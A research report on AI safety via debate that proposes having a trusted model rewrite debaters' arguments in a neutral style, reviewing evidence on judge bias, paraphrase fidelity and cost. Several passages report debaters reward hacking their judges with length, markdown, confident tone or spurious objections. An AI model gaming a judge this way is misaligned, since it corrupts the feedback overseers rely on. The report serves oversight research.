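# Rewriting AI debaters' arguments in a neutral style before they are judged

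## Debate, its judges and the problem of presentation

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea while at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The method is part of scalable oversight, which is research into how a weak supervisor can give accurate feedback to a stronger system.

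Prose can persuade a judge for reasons that have little to do with its content. One proposed remedy is to have another language model rewrite every argument in the same neutral style before the judge sees it.

### How a debate runs

In the 2018 version, two AI debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which one wins and which one loses. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday, where Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of argument to a point small enough for the judge to settle, instead of covering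 every consideration for and against each destination. This is supposed to let a judge who knows far less than the debaters keep up.

Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their answers, and both could choose the same one. Many later experiments assign the answers instead, so one debater has to defend something false. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned two copies of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words each and could not see what the other was writing in the same round. The researchers ran every debate twice, swapping the order of the arguments, because judges can favour whichever comes first or last.

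A judge can know less than the debaters in different ways. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), the debaters read a short story that the judge could see only through quotations. In other experiments, everyone has the same material, but the judge is a weaker model or a person without the relevant expertise.

### What the verdict is for

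A verdict settles the question at hand, but its main use is in training. Developers turn it into a reward for reinforcement learning, a procedure that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. Once training is over, as Irving and colleagues note, one can skip the debate and take the opening answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had one player, Alice, solve a mathematics problem and another, Bob, criticise the solution. They asked a judge model for its verdict eight times and gave each player a reward equal to its share of the votes, so six votes for Alice meant 0.75 for her and 0.25 for Bob.

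Over a long training run, a judge's random mistakes tend to cancel out, but its systematic ones do not. If the judge favours long answers, training will produce them. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Kenton and colleagues observed it in a version of their experiment without Bob, where the judge's marks for the solver kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell.

Endorsing a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning earns reward, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) make this point about their own results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out the argument a developer would need in order to call a debate-trained system safe, though they do not think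 anyone can make the whole argument convincing yet. One of its key assumptions is that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions that reach a judge.

### Why the truth is supposed to win

Debate rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Their clearest example involves counting primes. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below a very large number *x*, and the judge can only add, subtract and test a single number for primality. Alice must also give the count below *x*/2. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the two halves is also false, and Bob only has to say which. Alice must then split that half, which requires another false count, and Bob again picks out a false part. After *n* halvings of a range of size 2<sup>*n*</sup>, the dispute is about one number, which the judge can test.

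The general version treats the judge as a function *H* that takes the debate as input and returns 1 if Alice wins. In a debate of two statements on a question *q*, Alice has a winning case if there is some statement *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every reply *y* from Bob. With more turns, the "there is" and "for every" alternate further, and Irving and colleagues prove that perfect play with enough turns can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge of the same speed working alone could settle only much easier problems. They offer this result as an analogy, not a forecast. They hope that training will similarly settle into a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and that both debaters will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

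*H* can be any fast algorithm, such as the primality test in the example. A human judge, or a language model trained on human writing, reads *x* and *y* as paragraphs and may be influenced by their fluency, layout, technical vocabulary and confident tone. This makes the liar's task easier, because a good refutation has to outweigh whatever the liar can gain by sounding sure. Irving and colleagues hoped that being convincing would mean finding subtle counterarguments "rather than misleading salesmanship". They worried that a judge might keep believing a debater's one emotionally powerful point even after the opponent had shown that another of that debater's points was misleading.

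Both debaters are usually copies of the same model and so equally skilled at rhetoric, which may sometimes cancel its effects, but training experiments give reason to doubt that it always does. In a comment under the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a research note on training debaters by their success with a judge model, its author reports that the debater in early runs picked up simple stylistic cues that the judge liked. When defending a wrong answer, it would always begin by granting that the right one might look correct "at first glance", then say that a closer look favoured its own side. This trick is particularly useful to the debater defending the wrong answer, so its opponent's equal skill may not cancel it. The habit stopped being a problem once the researchers trained the judge alongside the debater, but they trained the judge on questions whose answers they already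 knew, and oversight is most needed where nobody knows the answers.

Kenton and colleagues encountered a cruder version of this problem in 2026. Without a length limit, Bob's criticisms kept getting longer, and he soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for longer text. They penalized criticisms above a word limit, which worked for limits up to 150 words but also kept Bob from properly explaining points where a longer explanation might have helped the judge. They think debate training will probably lead players to game the judge unless something restrains them, and they call for restraints that reduce clarity less.

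Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, also found that devices such as jargon and padding, taken together, moved human verdicts towards the side that used them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) examines a related setup where several models discuss a grade among themselves. It suggests that agents with a more dominant tone or more structured writing influence the others, but it proposes this as an explanation for poor results and does not measure the effect.

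Some experimenters also explicitly ask for rhetoric. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to "Use both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric" and reminded them that winning was the primary objective. This makes sense if the aim is to see how a judge copes with an advocate who is trying hard to win. But the resulting transcripts mix reasoning and rhetoric, so we can't tell from the verdict which of them the judge responded to.

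### Debate's record so far

Short debates between people in 2022 did not help judges answer hard questions about a text, but later experiments in which the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge had better results. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate on nine tasks with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. Debate outperformed consultancy on all nine, but on tasks where the judge had the same material as the debaters, it offered little or no improvement over the judge answering alone. Arnesen and colleagues then trained debaters to win, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points.

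The most encouraging recent result comes from a 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues. With Bob as critic and the word limit enforced, the judge's verdicts continued to track the truth for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held up. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, but the stability matters more because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

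Carro and colleagues instead tested whether a debate can pull judges away from a mistaken belief they already hold. Across five experiments they recruited 507 people, about half of whom started with the wrong general idea of the topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference well within chance. The consultant had the same instruction to use persuasive rhetoric, so having an opponent seems to matter. Pooling several people's votes and weighting them by confidence produced a larger rise, from 45.8% to 65.3%. None of these final figures is high for a choice between two options, where random guessing would average 50%.

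The results for model judges were much more mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this may be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop that chance does not explain. Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger models had little to gain because they already knew most of the facts. They concede that these judges were not much less capable than the debaters, and that no outside expert had verified the statements.

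Another finding bears directly on the claim about lies. When seven copies of the same model discussed a case after the debate, outnumbered judges who held the correct view gave it up 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges who held the false view switched to the correct one only 8.6% of the time. With a panel of different models, the pattern reversed. The false belief may have taken a firmer hold when the researchers planted it, so this result is only a warning. Still, debate's record is weakest with model judges, and developers who train on debates at scale will want models to give most of the verdicts because human time is expensive.

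Elasky and colleagues offer the best account so far of when a model judge benefits from debate. They tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. Debate improved the verdicts in three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the objection as if it were a witness's testimony. They acknowledge that five pairings are few. If they are right, rewriting arguments in a neutral style has limited value, because it will not make a judge check claims it would otherwise leave unchecked.

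### The proposal

The proposal puts a separate language model, the paraphraser, between the debaters and the judge. The paraphraser rewrites each debater's turn to fit a house style (a written set of rules on tone, length, layout and expressions of confidence), and the judge reads only the rewritten version. The same model rewrites both debaters' turns under the same rules. The paraphraser has to be trusted, a term that Arnesen and colleagues also apply to a model acting as judge. It means only that developers have grounds to believe the model is not working against the judge. A trusted paraphraser can still make careless mistakes, misunderstand arguments that are too hard for it, or favour one side without anyone intending it.

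A sample debate from Arnesen and colleagues illustrates what neutral rewriting might achieve. The debaters disagree about why a family in a science-fiction story is travelling. One opens by asserting that the story "explicitly" gives a missionary purpose, the other that it "explicitly" gives a financial one. The judge cannot read the story, and the adverb adds the same unearned certainty to both claims. If a paraphraser removes it from both sides, the judge has to compare the quotations offered for each claim. Rewriting could also help in training. If debaters are rewarded according to verdicts on the rewritten turns, a commanding tone earns them nothing, and they have more reason to look for better arguments.

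The same adverb shows how rewriting can damage an argument. "Explicitly" is also a claim about the story, and the opponent could have attacked it as an exaggeration, so a paraphraser that removes it protects the debater who overreached. Debate is especially vulnerable to such damage because it narrows a large question to one small disputed point, where a lost "unless" can decide the debate. The paraphraser is also a new point of failure. Because it rewrites everything both sides say, any bias it has will affect every verdict. Debaters in training will adapt to the paraphraser and the judge together, and will learn whatever tricks survive the rewriting. Spurious objections survive easily, since a faithful paraphrase of one is just as spurious. Kenton and colleagues describe a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which critics learned to win with such objections.

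No published experiment appears to have tested the full setup, in which a separate trusted model rewrites both debaters' turns. Most of the evidence comes from related work on paraphrase, writing style and model judges, often in settings where the author of the text had no opponent.

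## How the rewriting step works

Some debate experiments already process a debater's text before the judge reads it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued about a story that the judge could not see. A program checked each quotation against the story and labelled it verified or unverified, and the researchers told the judge to trust only the verified ones. A rewriting step would also come before the judge reads the text, but it could change every sentence instead of only labelling quotations.

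The closest precedent is a study outside debate, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), which compared experts' ratings of research ideas from people and from an AI system. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one format and style before blind review, so that the prose wouldn't reveal the source. The reviewers scored each proposal separately and no proposal attacked another, so the study shows that rewriting is practical, but not how it would affect an argument between two sides.

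### One turn, from debater to judge

After the debater writes a turn, a program finds the locked spans, which are pieces the paraphraser may not alter, such as numbers, formulas and quotations. The program replaces each span with a placeholder, the paraphraser rewrites the rest in the house style, and the program puts the spans back. A checker then compares the restyled turn with the original for fidelity, meaning that both make the same claims with the same strength and the same logical links. If the restyled turn passes, it goes to the judge.

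```
restyle(original, house_style) -> restyled turn, or FAILED
    masked, spans = lock(original)       # exact material becomes placeholders
    repeat at most twice:
        draft = paraphraser(masked, house_style)
        draft = unlock(draft, spans)     # exact material goes back in
        if checker(original, draft, house_style) passes:
            return draft
    return FAILED

debate(question, answers) -> verdict
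    for each of 3 rounds:
        for each debater:
            original = debater(question, own answer, earlier turns)
            restyled = restyle(original, house_style)
            store both
    return judge(question, answers, restyled turns only)
```

Debaters can tag the text that the paraphraser should leave unchanged. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had its debaters put key evidence in one kind of tag and source addresses in another. A program could lock the text inside such tags, but it would also have to verify that text, because a debater could tag a boast to keep it from being rewritten.

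The paraphraser could also check its own work, which would avoid the need for a second model. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried something similar by having GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice answers in the style of another model's reply, go through five questions about its draft, and then give a final version. In the example they print, one answer is that an action is permissible "only because of its effects". The restyled version adds "regardless of its consequences", a contradictory phrase copied from the other model's reply. The researchers had too many outputs to check by hand, so nobody knows how common such errors were, but the example is a good reason to have a different model do the checking.

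The system also needs a rule for turns that the paraphraser twice fails to rewrite properly. Sending the original to the judge would encourage debaters to write sentences the paraphraser can't handle, since those would keep their original style. Returning the turn to the debater and asking for simpler wording is safer, but it disadvantages debaters whose points really are complicated.

### How much to rewrite

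Researchers can avoid some rewriting by giving the debaters style rules. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026), the instructions to debaters ruled out greetings, bullet points, headings and markdown, the symbols that produce bold type and lists in chat programs. Carro and colleagues told their debaters not to end with a summary. Such rules take almost no effort to add, and a program can check most of them. A modest tone is much harder to enforce on a debater whose reward depends on winning.

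The lightest form of rewriting removes only the layout, which a short program can do. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing markdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. Two human annotators chose markdown only 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, so readability probably doesn't explain the stronger preferences. All five models are more than a year old, and newer judges may differ. Removing layout leaves the wording unchanged, but it can lose meaning that the layout carries, as in a table or a proof with numbered steps, and it doesn't change a commanding tone.

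Word substitution goes a little further. The paraphraser removes intensifiers, replaces loaded words and swaps needless jargon for ordinary terms, ideally from a list that anyone can inspect. This is difficult because a word's function depends on the sentence. "Significant" is often padding, but it has a precise meaning in a sentence about a statistical test. Substitution also leaves sentence rhythm and most padding unchanged.

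Sentence paraphrase can change the rhythm too. The instructions determine how much the paraphraser changes. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) provides a useful scale of instructions for editing peer reviews. Minimal editing corrects typos and grammar, moderate editing improves sentence structure, and extensive editing turns the review into a "polished, professional piece that effectively communicates its main points". Using the extensive instruction for debate would be a mistake, because the paraphraser could drop minor points and would add the polish that the rewriting step is supposed to remove.

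The evidence on what sentence paraphrasing removes is mixed. After Si and colleagues restyled the proposals in their study, experts trying to tell AI ideas from human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But the test was small, and the AI and human proposals already followed the same template and covered matching topics, so there were fewer differences for paraphrasing to remove. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference, a model judge's tendency to favour text it wrote itself. Restyling reduced the measured bias of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7% to 7.2%, but that of Qwen2.5-7B only from 8.4% to 5.9%. The new styles were "attractive" and "humorous", so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect of a neutral house style.

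*RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that differences in reasoning remain after a text is restyled. The researchers had a model rewrite students' mathematics in textbook style, then measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. With one measuring model, the students' steps had a perplexity of 90 before restyling and 261 after, compared with about 17 for AI-written steps. The new notation and step labels may account for some of the rise, but the rewriting clearly hadn't made the students' reasoning resemble the AI's. A paraphraser for debate probably has the same limitation, since it is meant to leave the reasoning unchanged.

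The heaviest degree of rewriting restates a debater's turn as numbered claims and reasons. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) has a prompt that could serve as a starting point, with instructions to write short sentences with one idea each and then review the result against the original. This removes padding, transitions and emphasis. It can also separate an exception from the claim it limits, leaving an "unless" three lines away, where the judge may overlook it.

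A fixed form can also make an argument look worse because it leaves fields blank. Gharat and Komiyama (2026), in *SGHA*, compared their system for finding research problems with several others. They put all the outputs into one form, with fields for things like assumptions, risks and ambiguities, and marked a field "not provided" if a system had produced nothing for it. Five model judges gave their system 7.61 out of 10 for handling ambiguity, and gave 2.81 to a rival running on the same language model. Much of the gap may be deserved, because their system is built to list ambiguities. But the form also had a field for that list, and a blank field looks like a failing. In a debate, someone whose whole case is a single counterexample would leave most of the form blank.

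Some manipulation survives any faithful rewrite, however heavy. Liu and colleagues built their debates from a content plan, which set out the arguments and evidence for each turn, and a separate style plan for the wording. Word substitution could undo most of their jargon, but their padded turns also contained an extra supporting reason, which a faithful paraphraser has to keep. Their attempts to fix the judge's attention on an early piece of information relied on the order of the material, so undoing them would mean rearranging the argument. They treated logical fallacies as style, but a false dilemma is a logical link between claims, so a faithful rewrite has to keep it. Rewriting also cannot change who speaks first, and their participants were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer opened and 41% when it spoke second.

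### A sample house style

The best starting point seems to be stripping the layout with a program, then paraphrasing the argument sentence by sentence. This can neutralise tone without forcing every argument into the same form. The rules below are an illustration, and nobody has tested how they affect verdicts.

1. Write plain paragraphs without headings, lists, bold type or exclamation marks.
2. Put one main claim in each sentence. Keep any condition or exception in the same sentence as the claim it limits.
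3. Keep every claim, reason and example in its original order, including material in brackets.
4. Do not correct errors, fill gaps or add links such as "therefore".
5. Copy locked spans exactly.
6. Keep the debater's level of confidence, using words from an approved list. Add no confidence words where the original has none.
7. Call the debaters "Debater A" and "Debater B".
8. Replace insults, praise and sarcasm with the factual claim they make. If they make none, delete them.
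9. Keep technical terms that have an exact meaning and replace other jargon with ordinary words.
10. Delete greetings, closing summaries and exact repetitions. Do not make the turn more than a tenth longer.

The rule about brackets has a precedent in the work of Si and colleagues, who told their model twice not to drop clarifications and examples in brackets. A debater is likely to put a sample size there too. They also told the model to replace any mention of an older version of Claude or LLaMA with the latest one, which would be unacceptable in a debate. That change keeps a research proposal up to date, but it would make a debater assert something about a different system.

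Suppose that two debaters disagree about whether a treatment works, and Debater A writes:

> The trial (n = 412) almost certainly rules out a benefit above 3 percentage points, unless dropout differed between arms; my opponent's '12% relative reduction' is noise.

A good restyling would be:

> The trial (n = 412) almost certainly rules out a benefit above 3 percentage points, unless dropout differed between arms. The '12% relative reduction' that Debater B cites is chance variation.

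| Original | Restyled | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence with a semicolon | Two sentences | Each main claim gets its own sentence, and the "unless" stays with the claim it limits. |
| "my opponent's" | "cited by Debater B" | The label is neutral and the judge can still tell whose figure it is. |
| "noise" | "chance variation" | The dismissive tone goes, but the claim that the figure is a fluke remains. |

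Everything else stays the same. The numbers and the quoted phrase are locked. "Arms" is kept because it is the standard term for the groups in a trial, and "almost certainly" because it states a probability and, this example assumes, is on the approved list. The restyling changes little because the original was already dense and fairly plain. Restyling a turn full of bluster would make it much shorter.

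Debater A could have used "noise" to mean that the trial can't distinguish the 12% from chance, which is a weaker claim and easier to defend. A paraphraser that chose this reading would help Debater A through its interpretation of one word.

The paraphraser must also preserve a gap in the original argument. The 3 percentage points are an absolute difference, and the 12% is a relative one. If 20% of untreated patients have the bad outcome, a 12% relative reduction lowers that to 17.6%, a benefit of only 2.4 points. The trial doesn't rule out a benefit that small, so both figures could be right. It is up to Debater B to point this out, so the paraphraser must not convert the figures or add a warning. It also must not join the two sentences with "therefore", because that would add an inference Debater A didn't make.

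### Who reads what

Rewriting turn by turn with a shared list of terms looks better than rewriting the whole transcript at once. It gives the checker a short text to compare and makes each restyled turn available for the next round. Without the shared list, "dropout" might become "withdrawal" in one turn and "attrition" in another, and a judge might take these for different things. Rewriting the whole transcript at once would avoid this problem and need only one call, but the paraphraser would see both cases and might smooth over a disagreement or move a point from one turn to another. It also couldn't start until the debate had ended, so neither debater would see what the judge was going to read.

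The debaters then need to know which version to answer. If Debater B sees only the original, it may spend much of its turn objecting to the word "noise", which the judge never sees. If it sees only the restyled turn, a mistake in the rewriting can lead it to refute a claim that Debater A never made. Showing it both versions and requiring it to answer the restyled one mostly avoids both problems. Debater A should also see both, since it is most likely to notice if its argument has changed.

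There is a good case for telling the rewriting model as little as possible, because a model that doesn't know the question has less opportunity to correct the answer. *RealMath-Eval* withheld the mathematics problem from the rewriting model and told it to keep wrong answers wrong and incomplete answers incomplete. It also told the model to replace vague expressions with precise mathematical language without changing the meaning. This is hard to do, because a student's step is often vague where the student was unsure.

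The paraphraser sometimes needs context, which can come from the list of terms when a term is unclear, or from the specific sentence the debater is answering when a reply is unclear. It doesn't need to know which answer the debater defends. Withholding that information is sensible but won't achieve much, since most turns make it obvious.

The same model should paraphrase both debaters' arguments. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compared how GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite personal narratives. All three shifted all 13 measured style features in the same direction, even when the prompt said only "rewrite", but the average effect size varied from 0.60 to 1.45. The exact figures may not carry over to arguments. If one model rewrote Debater A and another rewrote Debater B, their styles would differ again. Adding more paraphrasers might not cancel a bias they share, since all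 three models shifted style in the same direction. Changing the paraphraser between debates could still be useful in training, because it would make any one model's quirks harder for debaters to learn.

Whether the judge should ever see the original argument is harder to settle. A judge that never sees it can't notice a bad rewrite. But letting the judge ask for it at any time exposes the judge to the debater's style again, and gives debaters a reason to write turns that make the judge curious enough to ask.

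Seeing the manipulation might help the judge resist it. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. However, the researchers asked about manipulation only after the verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been quicker to find fault with its style. A reasonable compromise is to withhold the original arguments from the judge until the verdict, then give a second judge the original versions of a sample of debates. If the two judges often disagree, someone should check the rewriting.

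### Added cost and delay

Khan and colleagues ran three-round debates with a limit of 150 words per argument, or 900 words per debate, and judged each debate twice with the order of the debaters swapped. Each debate takes at least six calls to the debaters and two to the judge. Rewriting every turn separately adds six calls to the paraphraser and six to the checker, raising the total from 8 to 20. If one turn in ten fails its first check, redoing the rewrite and the check adds about one call per debate.

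These calls are short and fairly cheap. Soumik reports that a comparison, which takes two calls, costs about $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4. If rewriting or checking a turn costs as much as one of those calls, the 12 extra calls add about $0.006 per debate with Gemini or $0.09 with Claude.

Rewriting can take many more paraphrases when debaters produce several drafts of each argument. Khan and colleagues' strongest setup generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a scoring model rated most persuasive. A three-round debate has six arguments, so this makes 96 versions. If the scoring model is meant to predict the judge's reaction, it should read the restyled versions, and the paraphraser has to produce 96 of them instead of six. Judging the same debate repeatedly requires no extra rewriting, because every verdict can use the same restyled transcript.

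The delay from rewriting depends on whether the debaters have to wait for the restyled turns or only the judge does. Suppose rewriting a turn takes five seconds and checking it takes three. If both debaters write at the same time and respond to the original turns, the system can rewrite the early turns while the debate continues, and the judge waits eight seconds for the last round. If the debaters wait for the restyled turns, three rounds add 24 seconds. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), the second debater reads the transcript so far before writing its own argument. Waiting for restyled turns in that arrangement adds 48 seconds, because the six turns must be rewritten and checked one after another.

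None of these delays matters much for a human judge, who needs about four minutes to read 900 words. Human checking would take far more work. The first author of Si and colleagues' study checked all 49 human-written proposals for lost content, which is feasible for one experiment but not for a training run with many thousands of debates.

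## How cleanly rewriting removes style: evidence from text style transfer

Rewriting debaters' arguments only works if a model can change their style without changing their content. Researchers study this problem as text style transfer, which means changing one attribute of a text, such as formality or politeness, while keeping everything else the same. But Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, note that the field's working definition also covers turning a positive sentence into a negative one, which changes its meaning. Debate needs a stricter standard, so a method that scores well at style transfer could still change a debater's claims.

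### Measuring a rewrite

Researchers usually score a rewrite on style strength (whether the style changed as intended), content preservation (whether the rest of the meaning stayed the same) and fluency (whether it reads like normal, grammatical prose).

Researchers usually measure style strength with a classifier trained on examples of each style. The score is the percentage of rewrites that the classifier assigns to the target style. Researchers can also ask a large language model to rate style strength. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) compared both methods with human ratings of rewrites that changed the sentiment of English sentences. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match, and the classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.51.

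Model judges can reward generally good writing instead of the trait they are asked to rate. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) asked a model judge to rate how well responses suited a particular user. The responding model's score more than doubled when it was told to act as if it knew the user well, even though it was given no information about the user. Spohn and colleagues therefore ask about one trait at a time, on scales where neither end is better. To check for a house style, it would be safer to ask a judge how emphatic a turn is than whether it is suitably neutral.

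To measure content preservation, researchers compare the rewrite with the original or with a human-written version. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that two texts share. Embedding measures turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculate how close the lists are. Other measures generate questions about one text and check whether they have the same answers in the other. For fluency, researchers often use perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, because normal prose should be easy to predict. But *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* found that perplexity under GPT-2, an early language model, correlated only weakly with human fluency ratings.

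*Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (Pryzant, Diehl Martinez et al., 2019) shows that judging a rewrite by word overlap can be misleading. The paper used BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases, to compare automatic rewrites of biased sentences with rewrites by human editors. Leaving the biased sentence unchanged scored 91.3 out of 100, higher than four existing systems that tried to remove the bias.

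### Why removing style can cost content

Part of the conflict between style strength and content preservation comes from the measures. A similarity score falls whenever the wording changes, even if the researcher asked for the change. Pauli and colleagues built a set of 500 rewrites to show this. For each source sentence, one rewrite changed the style a lot but kept the content, while the other stayed closer to the original wording but contained an error. In one source sentence, the president of China is having lunch with the Brazilian president. The rewrite that keeps the content is gushing, with the "Great Presidents" strengthening important ties over lunch. In the plainer rewrite, which contains the error, the Chinese president enjoys lunch with the Brazilian first lady. On this set, many similarity measures did not correlate with human judgments of whether the content was preserved.

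Their alternative takes the intended style into account. For each word in the rewrite, a language model estimates how probable that word would be if the instruction had been to restyle the sentence, to paraphrase it or to repeat it. The score for a rewrite of *n* words is:

*C* = (1/*n*) Σ log max(*p*<sub>style</sub>, *p*<sub>paraphrase</sub>, *p*<sub>repeat</sub>)

The formula uses the highest of the three probabilities, so a word lowers the score only if it is unlikely under all three instructions. For example, "first lady" lowers the score, but "great" doesn't, because it is likely in a more positive version of the sentence.

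Better measurement won't remove the whole conflict, because the words that convey style often convey content too. In the headline "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician", Pryzant and colleagues' system changes "exposed" to "described", which removes the implication that the description is true. This suits an encyclopedia, but in a debate it deletes a claim that the opponent could have challenged, just as removing "explicitly" would.

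Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off between making an argument appropriate and preserving its content in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*. They trained LLaMA, an open language model, to rewrite arguments from online discussions that were abusive, overemotional or hard to follow. The reward combined a classifier's rating of the rewrite's appropriateness with a score for its similarity to the original. When only appropriateness counted, 96% of the rewrites were classified as appropriate, but their average similarity to the originals was 0.25. With equal weights, the figures were 83% and 0.47. When similarity counted for more, they were 37% and 0.81. Human raters also found that content was lost, giving the model trained only for appropriateness 2.65 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, compared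 with 4.75 for the model trained mainly for similarity.

The trade-off doesn't appear in every dataset. Pauli and colleagues compared human ratings in five existing collections of rewrites and found a negative correlation between style strength and content preservation in only one, where the rewrites changed sentiment. The correlation was 0.71 in a collection of simplified sentences. They suggest that some rewrites succeed or fail at everything, which would hide the trade-off.

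No system scores best on every measure, so the ranking can depend on how researchers combine the measures. The table compares the model that Ziegenbein and colleagues trained only for appropriateness with the same model before that training, when it only followed a prompt. The two weighted averages were calculated for this report from their results.

| | Prompt only | Trained for appropriateness |
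|---|---|---|
| Share of rewrites rated appropriate | 0.621 | 0.960 |
| Similarity to the original | 0.620 | 0.253 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 38.1 | 21.3 |
| Average of appropriateness and similarity, equal weights | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| The same average with 60% of the weight on appropriateness | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Geometric mean of appropriateness, similarity and 1/perplexity | 0.216 | 0.225 |

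With equal weights, the prompted model scores slightly higher than the trained one. The trained model scores higher if appropriateness gets more than about 52% of the weight. The researchers' combined score, the geometric mean of the three values (the cube root of their product), also favours the trained model, but only because its prose is more predictable. Without perplexity, which measures that predictability, the geometric mean is 0.62 for the prompted model and 0.49 for the trained one.

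None of these formulas suits debate, because a neutral tone can't make up for a changed claim. The fidelity check should come first, and style should be compared only among the turns that pass.

### From hidden representations to prompts

Some early neural systems tried to separate style from content inside the model. One network turned a sentence into vectors, a second tried to predict the style from them, and training penalised the first whenever the second succeeded. Another network then generated a new sentence from the vectors. But this only removes the signals that the second network has learned to use. Style also correlates with topic and many small choices of wording, so a new classifier could often still detect it. Gonen and Goldberg found in 2019 that methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings similarly hid the bias without removing it. For the same reason, a restyled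 argument that passes one style detector may still keep much of its original style, including traces of the model that wrote it.

Other researchers translated sentences into another language and back to try to remove the author's wording. Pryzant and colleagues tested one such system and found that its output was less fluent than the originals and exactly matched the human editor's version in only 10% of cases. Later systems first paraphrased a sentence to remove its distinctive wording, then used a second model to add the new style.

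Large language models made it possible to do the whole task with a prompt. Ziegenbein and colleagues tried this with four models of 6 to 7 billion parameters. The classifier rated 37% to 41% of the rewrites appropriate when the models had no special training, and 62% to 65% after the researchers had trained them to follow instructions in general, without showing them any pairs of original and rewritten arguments.

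### Neutral rewriting

The closest work to a neutral house style uses edits from Wikipedia, where editors following the neutral point of view policy avoid stating opinions as facts and prefer nonjudgmental language. Pryzant and colleagues collected about 180,000 sentence pairs, each showing the text before and after an edit that the editor had justified by this policy. They trained two systems on pairs in which the editor had changed or deleted a single word. One system identified the loaded words before editing them, and the other did both in one step.

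Crowdworkers compared each new sentence with the original, rating the change in bias from -2 to 2 and the change in meaning from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different). On average, the Wikipedia editors' edits reduced bias by 0.55 points and changed the meaning by 1.13. The two-step system scored 0.47 and 1.00, and the other system scored 0.42 and 0.76. The edits that removed more bias on average also changed the meaning more, and the experienced human editors were highest on both measures. Raters often disagreed about meaning, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a one-word edit can clearly change what a sentence says.

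The researchers could also choose which words the system should edit. When they selected "assassination", it wrote "killing", and for "massacre" it wrote "incident". Both replacements sound calmer, but each drops a fact a debater might need, that someone targeted the victim in the first case and that many people died in the second.

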